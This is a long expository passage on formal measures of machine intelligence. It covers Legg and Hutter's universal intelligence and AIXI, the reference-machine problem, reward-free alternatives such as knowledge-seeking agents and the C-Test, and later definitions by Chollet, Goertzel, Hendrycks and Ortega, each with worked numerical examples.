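Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, because any equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of $k$, but its fifth value is 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

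Someone who follows Occam's razor can still be unlucky. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note for a "yes", and the questioner keeps it for a "no". By the 13th note, any intelligent player will be saying "yes" every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the 13th note, so a player too dim to notice the pattern may survive. Legg and Hutter want a measure that favours the intelligent player on average, even though the dim one sometimes does better.

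They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(\mu)$ of an environment $\mu$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed universal computer, which they call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. An environment of complexity $K$ gets a weight of $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. No program may be the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

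An environment can be complex without being difficult. For example, a complex environment can give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Every agent does perfectly in it, but it still has a small weight because it is complex.

Putting these choices together gives the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $E$ is the set of all computable environments with bounded total reward.

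| Informal definition | Formula |
|---|---|
| An agent | $\pi$ |
| Ability to achieve | $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ |
| Goals | No symbol; each environment $\mu$ includes its own rule for giving rewards |
| A wide range of environments | The sum over $E$ |
| Not mentioned (Occam's razor) | $2^{-K(\mu)}$ |

The definition has no separate symbol for the goal because changing the goal changes the environment. The Two Coins Game and the version that rewards wrong guesses have the same coins and observations, but they are separate terms in the sum. An agent has to discover from its rewards which game it is in, so its score depends both on working out the goal and on reaching it, as a pigeon's does.

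This weighting also makes simple goals count for more than complicated ones, because the program for an environment has to contain the rule for its rewards. If the rule takes 50 more bits to state, the environment's weight is divided by about $10^{15}$. The informal definition doesn't require this. Legg and Hutter defend Occam's razor as a way of guessing how the world works, but that isn't obviously a reason to care less about goals that are hard to describe.

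### A calculation with three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist does perfectly in the most complex one and earns no reward in the other two. A simple learner does moderately well in the two simpler ones.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's return | Simple learner's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
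| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 0.1 |

The specialist's score is $\tfrac{1}{32} \times 1 \approx 0.03$. The learner's is

$$\tfrac14 \times 0.6 + \tfrac18 \times 0.5 + \tfrac1{32} \times 0.1 \approx 0.22$$

An agent that performed perfectly in every environment would score about 0.41. Raising the learner's return in environment A from 0.6 to 0.75 would increase its score by more than the specialist's entire score.

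With the full set of environments, the imbalance is far greater. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, playing chess perfectly would add at most $2^{-1000}$ to an agent's score. The weights of all environments add up to a finite number, so those above a certain complexity together contribute less than a millionth. An agent that could handle only the simpler ones would therefore score within a millionth of the maximum. Legg and Hutter say that a very high score requires good performance in most simple environments and reasonable performance in many complex ones. This is true if "very high" means extremely close to the maximum, but performance on hard problems changes the score by only a minute amount.

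### Ranking simple agents

To check that the measure agrees with common sense, Legg and Hutter compare a series of agents.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Picks every action with equal probability | All patterns |
| Deep Blue | Plays chess | Everything except chess |
| Basic learner | Records which reward followed each action after each observation; takes the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise | Patterns that depend on earlier steps |
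| Learner with memory | Does the same, but takes the last two cycles into account | Rewards beyond the next one |
| Forward-looking learner | Does the same, but adds up the next two rewards it expects | Longer patterns and plans |

They rank the basic learner above both the random agent and Deep Blue, then the learner with memory, then the forward-looking learner.

Memory matters in the environment that gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ whenever the agent's last action differed from the one before. The agent can go up or down and observes nothing. If it alternates from the start, its total reward is $\tfrac18 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = 0.25$, since the first reward comes only after two actions. The learner with memory can discover this strategy, but the basic learner can't because it cannot connect an action with the previous one.

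The basic learner does worse here than the random agent, which changes its action half the time and gets an average reward of 0.125. If the basic learner goes up, then down, and gets a reward, it credits "down" and keeps going down, which brings no further reward. If it breaks ties at random, its average reward is only about 0.09. Legg and Hutter claim only that the basic learner beats the random agent in almost all environments, and they argue for their ranking informally.

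An agent has to look ahead to do well in their slide environment. At the bottom of a playground slide in cycle $k$, it can rest for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ or climb for no reward. From the top it always slides down in the next cycle, and sliding in cycle $k$ earns $2^{-k}$. Over two cycles starting at cycle $k$, resting earns $2^{-k-4} + 2^{-k-5}$, or about $0.09 \times 2^{-k}$, while climbing and then sliding earns $0.5 \times 2^{-k}$, more than five times as much. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb.

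Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank. They expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. In more complex environments, some learning algorithms might do better.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Suppose someone picks an environment at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and does not tell the agent which one it is. The agent's expected reward is then proportional to its universal intelligence. AIXI has the highest score because it maximizes expected reward under this uncertainty.

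AIXI begins with the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and adjusts them according to how probable each environment makes the history so far. It then considers every possible continuation and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In the three-environment example, the initial weights for A, B and C are in the ratio 8:4:1. If the first observation is impossible in A and equally likely in B and C, AIXI then gives B a probability of 80% and C a probability of 20%. Suppose one action would bring a total reward of 0.3 in B and nothing in C, and another would bring nothing in B and 1 in C. The expected totals are 0.24 for the first action and 0.20 for the second, so AIXI takes the first.

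Legg and Hutter derived universal intelligence from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top rank is therefore not independent evidence that the agent is intelligent or that the measure is sound.

The agent that performs best on average need not perform best in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it. Google's self-driving system, for example, would drive more safely than AIXI but do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

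### A score that nobody can compute

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, so statisticians test for many particular ones. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, a sequence constructed with a hidden pattern could pass them all and count as random. Legg and Hutter similarly propose to estimate universal intelligence from a sample of environments, using a computable measure of complexity that accounts for a program's running time.

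This is a good defence of the concept, but we cannot tell from the formula alone which of two real agents is more intelligent, because an estimate also depends on the sample and on the substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

AIXI is uncomputable, but computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its score. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with an agent that looks up AIXI's actions in a table for the first $k$ steps, then repeats one action forever. Because they discount rewards, the later steps hardly affect the score if $k is large enough. The philosopher Ned Block thought that a machine that only looks up its answers would not really be intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent works if it can solve a huge range of problems.

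Another objection rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all methods perform equally well on a uniform average over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter answer that their average is not uniform, so the theorems do not apply. The measure therefore needs unequal weights, since without them all agents might score the same.

### Rewards that add up to at most 1

A game can easily keep its total reward below 1, but this limit seems unrealistic if the environment is the whole universe. Legg and Hutter reply that a more accurate model would apply the limit only to the separate goal system that issues the rewards. Discounting the rewards would be one way to impose the limit.

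The limit still affects what counts as success under the measure. A Two Coins Game that gives a reward of 1 for every right guess forever is not admissible, so someone has to shrink the rewards. Suppose the reward for a right guess in round $k$ is $2^{-k}$ and each coin lands heads 80% of the time. An agent that always guesses 1 has an expected return of 0.32. One that counts heads for ten rounds and then switches to 2 gains an extra $0.32 \times 2^{-10}$, or about 0.0003. If the reward is instead 0.001 per right guess for 1,000 rounds, the same switch nearly doubles the expected return, from 0.32 to about 0.64.

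The measure allows both versions, so it includes many degrees of patience rather than the single one that a discount factor would set. It gives more weight to those that are simpler to program.

### The choice of reference machine

The most serious objection is that the measure depends on the computer that runs the programs, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter note that any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed extra program, so changing the machine can raise complexities by at most a constant number of bits. They admit that the ranking of agents can still change, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

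A difference of a few bits in complexity can greatly change agents' scores. In the three-environment example, if another reference machine gives A a complexity of 5 and C a complexity of 2, the specialist's score rises to 0.25 and the learner's falls to about 0.11. The specialist then counts as more than twice as intelligent as the learner.

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is just as vulnerable. Let $\xi$ be the weighted average of all environments for some reference machine. For any computable policy $\pi$ and any small $\varepsilon > 0$, there is another set of weights that makes an agent like AIXI follow $\pi$ for as long as $\xi$ gives $\pi$ an expected value above $\varepsilon$. They call these weights a dogmatic prior.

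Their construction uses an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it gives a reward of 0 for ever, which they call hell. The new average is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same observations and rewards, so its belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ whatever happens. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any departure from $\pi$ leads to hell, so it expects at most 0.0099 from departing. If it expects more than 0.01 from following $\pi$, it keeps following $\pi$.

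The policy $\pi$ can be poor. Suppose an agent has to predict a series of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can keep following it and average one third, even though guessing at random would average one half.

The theorem has three consequences for universal intelligence:

- An AIXI built with one reference machine can score close to the minimum when the tester uses another.
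- Even an AIXI with sensible weights can score close to 0 on a rigged measure. The rigged measure gives nearly all its weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine makes its score almost the highest possible.

Requiring that the two machines can simulate each other with short programs does not help much. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. To simulate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs enough bits to describe $\pi$, which may be very few if $\pi$ is the policy of doing nothing. Someone would also still have to choose which machine counts as ordinary.

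A pure predictor does not have this problem, because it observes the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly. A bad choice of machine therefore causes only a limited number of mistakes. An agent, however, observes only the results of the actions it takes, so if it avoids an action because it wrongly expects a bad result, it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, since for each policy some environment rewards exactly what it does. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the reference machine.

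Nobody has found a natural universal machine to use as the reference. One attempt sought a stable probability for each machine, based on how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but no such stable distribution exists. Hutter later viewed the measure's dependence on the choice of machine more favourably, suggesting in a joint article with Samuel Alexander that it may reflect the existence of many kinds of intelligence. A machine on which chess environments have short programs would then give a measure of chess intelligence, and Deep Blue could score near the top. This makes the measure more flexible, but it gives up Legg and Hutter's claim that universal intelligence does not depend on any subjective criteria.

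### Letting the environments vote

One could try to avoid weights altogether by treating environments as voters, as Alexander (2019) does in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. Each environment votes for the agent that earned more reward in it. In the three-environment example, the learner beats the specialist by two votes to one, whatever the environments' complexities.

Majority voting can produce circular preferences, however, like those between the three cleaning robots. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with finitely many voters, a rule for combining rankings can satisfy two modest conditions only if a single voter decides every result. The result must respect any unanimous preference, and the order of two candidates must depend only on how voters rank those two.

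An agent's total reward in a single environment is not enough to measure its intelligence. For any deterministic agent in a deterministic environment, Alexander describes a second agent that repeats the first one's actions in the same order and ignores everything it receives. Both earn the same total reward, so that score alone cannot distinguish an intelligent agent from one that replays a fixed sequence of actions.

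With infinitely many voters, rules without a dictator do exist. They depend on a free ultrafilter, which is in effect a complete list of the groups of environments that can win a vote. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down. Alexander's comparison therefore has the same practical problem as universal intelligence, and it requires choosing an ultrafilter instead of a reference machine.

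### Rewards and punishments

Legg and Hutter's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can score below zero. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows rewards from −1 to 1. It defines a dual for each environment, in which every reward has the opposite sign, and a dual for each agent, which reacts to rewards as the original would react to punishments.

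Suppose an agent has two buttons. In round $k$, the left button gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ and the right button gives $-2^{-k}$. In the dual environment, the signs are reversed. Suppose both environments have a complexity of 3 bits. A learner presses the left button first. If the reward is positive, it keeps pressing left, and otherwise it presses right from then on.

| Agent | Return in the original | Return in the dual | Contribution to its score |
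|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Learner | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Learner's dual | 0 | −1 | −0.125 |

The agent that always presses left is lucky in one environment and equally unlucky in the other. Alexander and Hutter prove that this holds in general. If every environment has the same complexity as its dual, then

$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = -\Upsilon(\pi)$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the dual of $\pi$. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score must be exactly 0. Without the symmetry, a reference machine could have a very short program for an environment that pays everyone the maximum, and every agent would get a positive score.

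A suitable machine is easy to construct. The first bit of each program sets whether its numbers are rewards or punishments, so an environment and its dual differ only in that bit. This removes one source of bias but does not solve the reference-machine problem, because almost any machine, including a badly chosen one, can be converted this way.

A similar condition could ensure that renaming the actions does not affect an agent's score. This would exclude the machine that punishes AIXI for its first action, because an agent that used another name for that action would have to get the same score. It would not exclude a machine that favours agents for repeating their first action, whatever that action is called.

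Alexander and Hutter leave open whether a strongly negative score means low intelligence. Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test must know the answers. The absolute value of the score would measure an agent's ability to push its total reward to either extreme, while the signed score measures performance. If the tester uses reward to tell the agent what to do, an agent with a strongly negative score is capable but has the goal backwards, and the tester could use it by reversing the rewards.

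### Is reward enough?

Universal intelligence uses reward to measure an ability, however the agent acquired it. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) goes further, proposing that all the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception, memory and language, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The paper argues that these abilities arise from the pursuit of a single simple reward in a sufficiently rich environment, without a designer having to reward each one directly. This claim differs from the reward hypothesis, which concerns what goals a reward can express.

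A squirrel that maximises its food has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead potential thieves. The choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent given a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collected would have to find pebble beaches and understand the tides. To collect more, it might have to persuade people to help, invent new ways of quarrying or set up a company. The example also shows that an agent's intelligence need not depend much on how useful its goal is.

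The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and found it hard to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned them all together and discovered new openings. The same method then produced different skills in chess.

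Part of the argument is true almost by definition. If nobody can get the highest reward in an environment without using language, an agent that gets the highest reward must use language. The argument still needs evidence that ordinary rewards in the natural world require abilities like language, and that an agent can learn them. Legg and Hutter joke that bacteria, which live in the same world as people, might be the most intelligent life on Earth if intelligence were measured by number of offspring. Silver and colleagues grant that an agent's machinery limits what it can do. Their conjecture about learning therefore applies only to sufficiently powerful agents, and they don't guarantee how quickly these would learn.

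They also do not claim that an agent can learn everything from the reward signal alone. It can learn to predict its observations and copy other agents, as long as this helps it get reward later. This answers Turing's objection that rewards carry too little information. Large language models are not a clear test of the hypothesis, because they learn language from text before they get any rewards. Silver and colleagues expected learning from text alone to be too limited, because existing text does not contain the solution to every new problem.

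In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander considers an ability missing from the list in *Reward is enough*, which is designing reinforcement learning agents. People can do this, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to as well. Alexander asks whether any environment's rewards would teach an agent to do it. Proving that agents can learn chess would not be enough. One would also have to show that they can design agents that learn chess, and agents that design such agents, and so on without end.

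Alexander sketches an environment that might deal with all of these at once. In it, the agent must repeatedly write a program for a new agent, together with a proof that the program is an agent and will never get stuck. The reward is a measure $f$ of how good the new agent is. The environment also sets the length of each answer, because otherwise the original agent might get more reward by writing many short, poor programs.

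The difficulty is finding $f$. Universal intelligence is the best-known candidate, but nobody can compute it. Approximations exist, but they may not measure what Silver and colleagues mean by a "sufficiently powerful" agent, a phrase the researchers never define. Alexander doubts that running today's best agents in this environment would produce dramatic results, but he does not claim that machines can never design such agents.

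Alexander's argument shows that "Reward is enough" is hard to prove, but not that it is false. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might design other agents to gather them, even though nobody rewarded it for designing agents. Alexander replies that we could not be sure it needed to, because it might find another way to get the pebbles. It is reasonable to demand that certainty of a proof, but Silver and colleagues put forward a conjecture. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has only just begun to automate AI research. Even if it succeeds, the systems involved may owe much of their ability to human text, so their success would not show that reward was enough.

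### The theory in 2025 and 2026

Genewein and colleagues use universal AI as a fixed point for thinking about machines more capable than large organisations of people, and they describe this endpoint as theoretically well understood. That is a fair description of AIXI's equations, but the choice of reference machine is still open, so the endpoint is a family of agents with different initial beliefs.

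While Wyeth and Hutter look beyond reward, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) keeps it but removes AIXI's model of the environment. Its agent, AIQI, uses its entire history to predict directly how much reward will follow each action, without simulating what might happen next. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random with a small fixed probability. AIQI is in effect a far more powerful version of Legg and Hutter's basic learner, but it remembers its entire history and looks much further ahead.

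Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible performance, if its parameters suit that distance and the true pattern of its returns is among those it considers. No one had proved this before for an agent without a model of its environment. Neither AIXI nor any other agent that never acts at random can meet the same standard for every $\varepsilon$ below a quarter.

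This standard requires success in each environment separately, so unlike universal intelligence, it does not depend on a weighted average. But it compares an agent only with the best that is still possible after what has already happened. An agent that ruins its prospects early can therefore count as optimal from then on, while its universal intelligence would be low if it did this in many simple environments. Leike and Hutter had warned about a similar, weaker standard, which an agent can meet by walking into a trap where every action is equally bad.

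## Definitions of intelligence that replace reward or do without it

Universal intelligence counts only reward, so it gives an agent no credit for understanding its environment if the agent does not care about reward. Suppose each coin in the Two Coins Game lands heads 80% of the time. After enough rounds, an agent knows this, and knows that 2 is the best guess. But it does not care about the money, and it uses its guesses to write down the probability of heads. In base three, 0.8 is 0.21012101..., so the agent guesses 2, 1, 0, 1 over and over. It wins 33% of its rounds, about as many as an agent that guesses at random, while an agent that wanted the money would guess 2 every time and win 64%.

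Legg and Hutter's first premise is that nobody can observe intelligence that pursues no goal. This does not rule out the coin-watcher, because anyone who can read base three can see how much it has learned. It has a goal of a kind, but not the one that earns reward, so even if intelligence can be observed only when an agent pursues a goal, that goal need not be reward.

On the symmetric version of the measure, which allows punishments, the coin-watcher scores 0, like any agent that ignores reward. Alexander and Hutter note that using the absolute value of the score would fit better with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The coin-watcher would still score 0 under that change.

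*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls it debatable whether intelligence requires goals, but assumes a numerical reward for practical reasons. Practicality is a good reason to use reward in a test, but a weaker reason to include it in a definition.

### A utility function in place of reward

In Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI, the designer writes a utility function that gives a number to each possible history of actions and observations, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The usual sum of discounted rewards is one such function. Another would give 1 to any history in which the agent's guesses spell out the coins' bias. The designer has built in what counts as success, so the agent needs neither reward nor language to learn it.

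Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change a history's value only slightly. Without this requirement, a best policy may not exist. Suppose an agent's utility is $1 - 1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$, and 0 if it never does. Pressing one step later is always slightly better, so no policy is best, and an agent that waits forever gets 0.

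The designer also has to consider histories that end. AIXI's beliefs cover every program that might be producing its observations. Some of these programs stop without producing another observation, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter write that the missing probability can be interpreted either as the chance that the agent dies or as the agent's ignorance of what comes next.

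In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-in-two chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by a half, the second by a quarter, and so on.

| How the agent treats the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| As death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
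| As ignorance, assuming the lowest rewards possible here | 1 | 4/3 |
| By rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent avoids the risk only in the first case. In the second, it assumes that it will keep receiving at least 1 per step, the lowest reward in this environment. If a reward of 0 were possible, the pessimistic agent would value the risky policy at 2/3, just as if the missing probability meant death. This is why the standard theory, in which rewards start at 0, could leave open whether the missing probability means death or ignorance. A designer who replaces reward with a utility function has to decide, for example by choosing what value to give a history that stops after ten steps. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches the chance of death, but they do not think that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism.

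Utility-based AIXI is a design for an agent, not a measure of intelligence. A tester does not know an unfamiliar agent's utility function, and cannot just pick the one that best fits its behaviour, because every policy maximises some utility function. A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, suggests averaging over all utility functions and giving simpler ones more weight. But the coin-watcher would score badly on nearly every function except its own. An agent willing to pursue any goal would also score badly, because without a reward it could not tell which function the tester was using.

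### Agents that value information

Laurent Orseau, one of the inventors of the delusion box, designed agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. An information-seeking agent values an observation $e$ by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about its environment:

$$\text{information gain} = H(w) - H(w \mid e)$$

Here $w$ is the set of probabilities the agent gives to the possible environments, and $H$ measures their uncertainty in bits. The agent calculates the gain from its own beliefs, so nobody has to tell it what counts as success.

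At the lock with 1,024 codes, this agent would search as systematically as an agent that wanted the lock open. When two codes are left, trying one shows which is right. If that code fails, this agent knows the other is right but, unlike the other agent, has no reason to enter it, so the lock stays shut.

Information-seeking agents also avoid a weakness of AIXI, which can wrongly believe that an action is disastrous and so never test it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that these agents can concentrate on exploring because they do not have to balance it against collecting reward. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), they even learn to predict the results of actions they did not take.

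The choice of what to value still matters. Orseau's entropy-seeking agent values unpredictable observations, so a fair coin gives it one bit per toss forever, even after it knows the coin is fair and the tosses teach it nothing. The information-seeking agent would then stop valuing the tosses.

*AIXIjs* (2017) argues that knowledge, unlike an arbitrary reward or utility function, is objective once someone has chosen a class of environments and their initial probabilities. That choice brings back the problem of the reference machine, because the initial probabilities determine how much an agent can learn from each observation. Also, nobody can set a task for an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward unless the task happens to teach it something.

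### Questions with right answers

A tester can also do without reward by asking for an answer. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test consists of letter sequences like those in many IQ tests. One item is

$$a,\ a,\ z,\ c,\ y,\ e,\ x,\ \_$$

The first, third, fifth and seventh letters (a, z, y, x) go backwards through the alphabet, wrapping from a to z. The letters between them (a, c, e) skip one letter each time. The blank belongs to this second series, so the answer is g.

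This item has a complexity of 12. The easier sequence a, d, g, j, whose answer is m, has a complexity of 9. Hernández-Orallo's measure of complexity is computable because it also counts running time. He includes only items with one explanation much simpler than the others, so that the right answer depends less on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave sensible results with people. In 2007 they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test.

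The letters in the C-Test contain no reward, but the person or program taking the test has to know that the aim is to fill in the blank. A tester can explain this to a person, and a programmer can build it into a program, but Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid relying on either. Their own objection is that the test is passive, because an answer has no effect on what comes next. A good score shows that an agent can predict, but not that it can use its predictions to get anything done.

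Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) rely far more on explanation in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists based on over a century of statistical work on human test results. Ten broad abilities, including reasoning, general knowledge and several kinds of memory, each count for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

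Most of the example tasks are questions or instructions in English, so they both require and test an understanding of language. This is an advantage over reward, because a tester who can explain the task need not wonder, as Zentall did with his pigeons, whether a low score reflects a poor memory or a misunderstanding. Adaptation is the only listed ability that closely resembles what the pigeons had to do. The system must use feedback on its performance to work out an unstated rule for sorting things.

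The drawback is that the scale leaves out flies and dogs. Legg and Hutter also objected more generally to using human tests on machines, because a computer could get a respectable score by combining a separate program for each familiar type of question and still be nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and by advising testers to reword questions that a model may have seen in training.

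Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total score can hide a serious gap. A system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. To address this, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequate ability in every area, and compares models using different kinds of average. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, so it would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to zero.

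*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds another gap in the human-abilities definition, which does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. If it is, a system could reach 100% without ever pursuing a goal other than those it had just been given. The definition would then count an agent with no goals between questions as intelligent, although Legg and Hutter's first premise seems to exclude such an agent.

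### How fast an agent learns

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can produce skill at any known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours of practice and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition. The idea has a long history in psychology. Legg and Hutter quote H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity".

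To measure how much a task requires generalisation, Chollet compares two programs. One is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and the other is the shortest that does well enough in the final test. The difficulty is

$$\frac{H(\text{test solution} \mid \text{training solution})}{H(\text{test solution})}$$

where $H$ now stands for Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the test solution is 100 bits long, and someone who has the training solution needs another 40 bits to produce it. The difficulty is then 0.4. If the training solution already passes the test, the difficulty is 0. In CoinRun, "run to the right" is a short training solution, but it fails once the coin moves, so the test has a difficulty above 0.

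Each task in Chollet's definition has a scoring function that produces a score for the tester and feedback for the system. The feedback can be the whole score, part of it or nothing. Chollet assumes that the system aims to do well, and says he does not try to model why. A system without that aim would therefore get a low score here too.

Chollet wants tests to assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry, so they should not rely on language or even on learned symbols such as arrows. He designed the ARC puzzles, the forerunners of ARC-AGI-3, to meet these conditions.

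Chollet deliberately gives up universality. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. He takes such results as evidence that human intelligence is specialised, and argues that any measure has to begin by choosing which tasks matter. Legg and Hutter rejected human-centred measures, but their choice of reference machine also determines, much less visibly, which environments matter.

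### Choosing which goals matter

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, makes this choice part of the formula. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel separates goals from environments and gives each its own weight. If we leave out the time allowed for each goal, his "pragmatic general intelligence" is

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g}$$

where $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of the environment, $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu,g}$ is how well the agent achieves it. Suppose the only environment is a kitchen, where washing up has a weight of 0.9 and juggling plates a weight of 0.1. A robot that scores 0.5 at washing up and 1 at juggling gets 0.55 overall. In universal intelligence, by contrast, a goal counts for less merely because it takes longer to describe.

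Goertzel's agent receives a goal as input, along with a reward that depends on that goal. If the agent understands the code in which the goal is given, it doesn't have to discover the goal by trial and error. Someone must choose the weights in the formula, so two testers may rank the same agents differently.

A second version of the measure divides an agent's achievement by the computing resources it uses. An agent that scores 0.8 with four units gets 0.2, and one that scores 0.6 with two units gets 0.3. Legg and Hutter had rejected this idea, writing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Goertzel measures breadth separately, by how evenly an agent's competence is spread across situations. An agent equally competent in eight equally weighted situations has a breadth of 3 bits, and a program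 that can only play chess has a breadth of 0.

Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, wonders whether reward would be a useful concept for minds far beyond the human level. He suggests that maximising it might be a habit of early minds that live with scarcity. He calls these ideas speculative and offers no other measure for the more advanced minds.

### Purpose from imitation

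Children learn to apologise and take turns largely by picking up what other people do and say. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) builds a theory of agents on this kind of learning. The agent considers all programs that could generate a complete record of actions and observations, and gives shorter programs more weight. To act, it predicts the next action in the record and takes it. If the record contains the pairs (3, 6) and (5, 10), followed by an 8 and a gap, the agent will probably fill the gap with 16.

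Ortega's agent updates its beliefs only on how the world responds, because it must not treat its own actions as evidence. For example, a dog might be unsure whether dogs in its position turn left or right, and happen to turn left. If it counted this turn as evidence, it would become more confident that left is correct merely because it had gone left.

For each gap, something like a coin toss decides whether the world fills it in or the agent has to. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the agent has to, and $w$ the agent's initial weight for the program that correctly describes the world. If each gap has one right answer, then

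$$\mathbf{E}[\text{number of mistakes}] \le \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

With $w = 2^{-100}$ and a fair coin, the agent makes at most 69 mistakes on average, even if the questions never end and new ones keep appearing. If it has to answer nine times out of ten, the limit rises to 624, because it sees fewer worked examples for each answer it gives.

The limit depends on the coin toss. If the world filled in only the gaps whose answers were small numbers, predicting those correctly would not show that the agent could handle the rest. The proof also fails if the agent can tell beforehand whether it will have to answer, since it might then learn one pattern for watching and another for acting.

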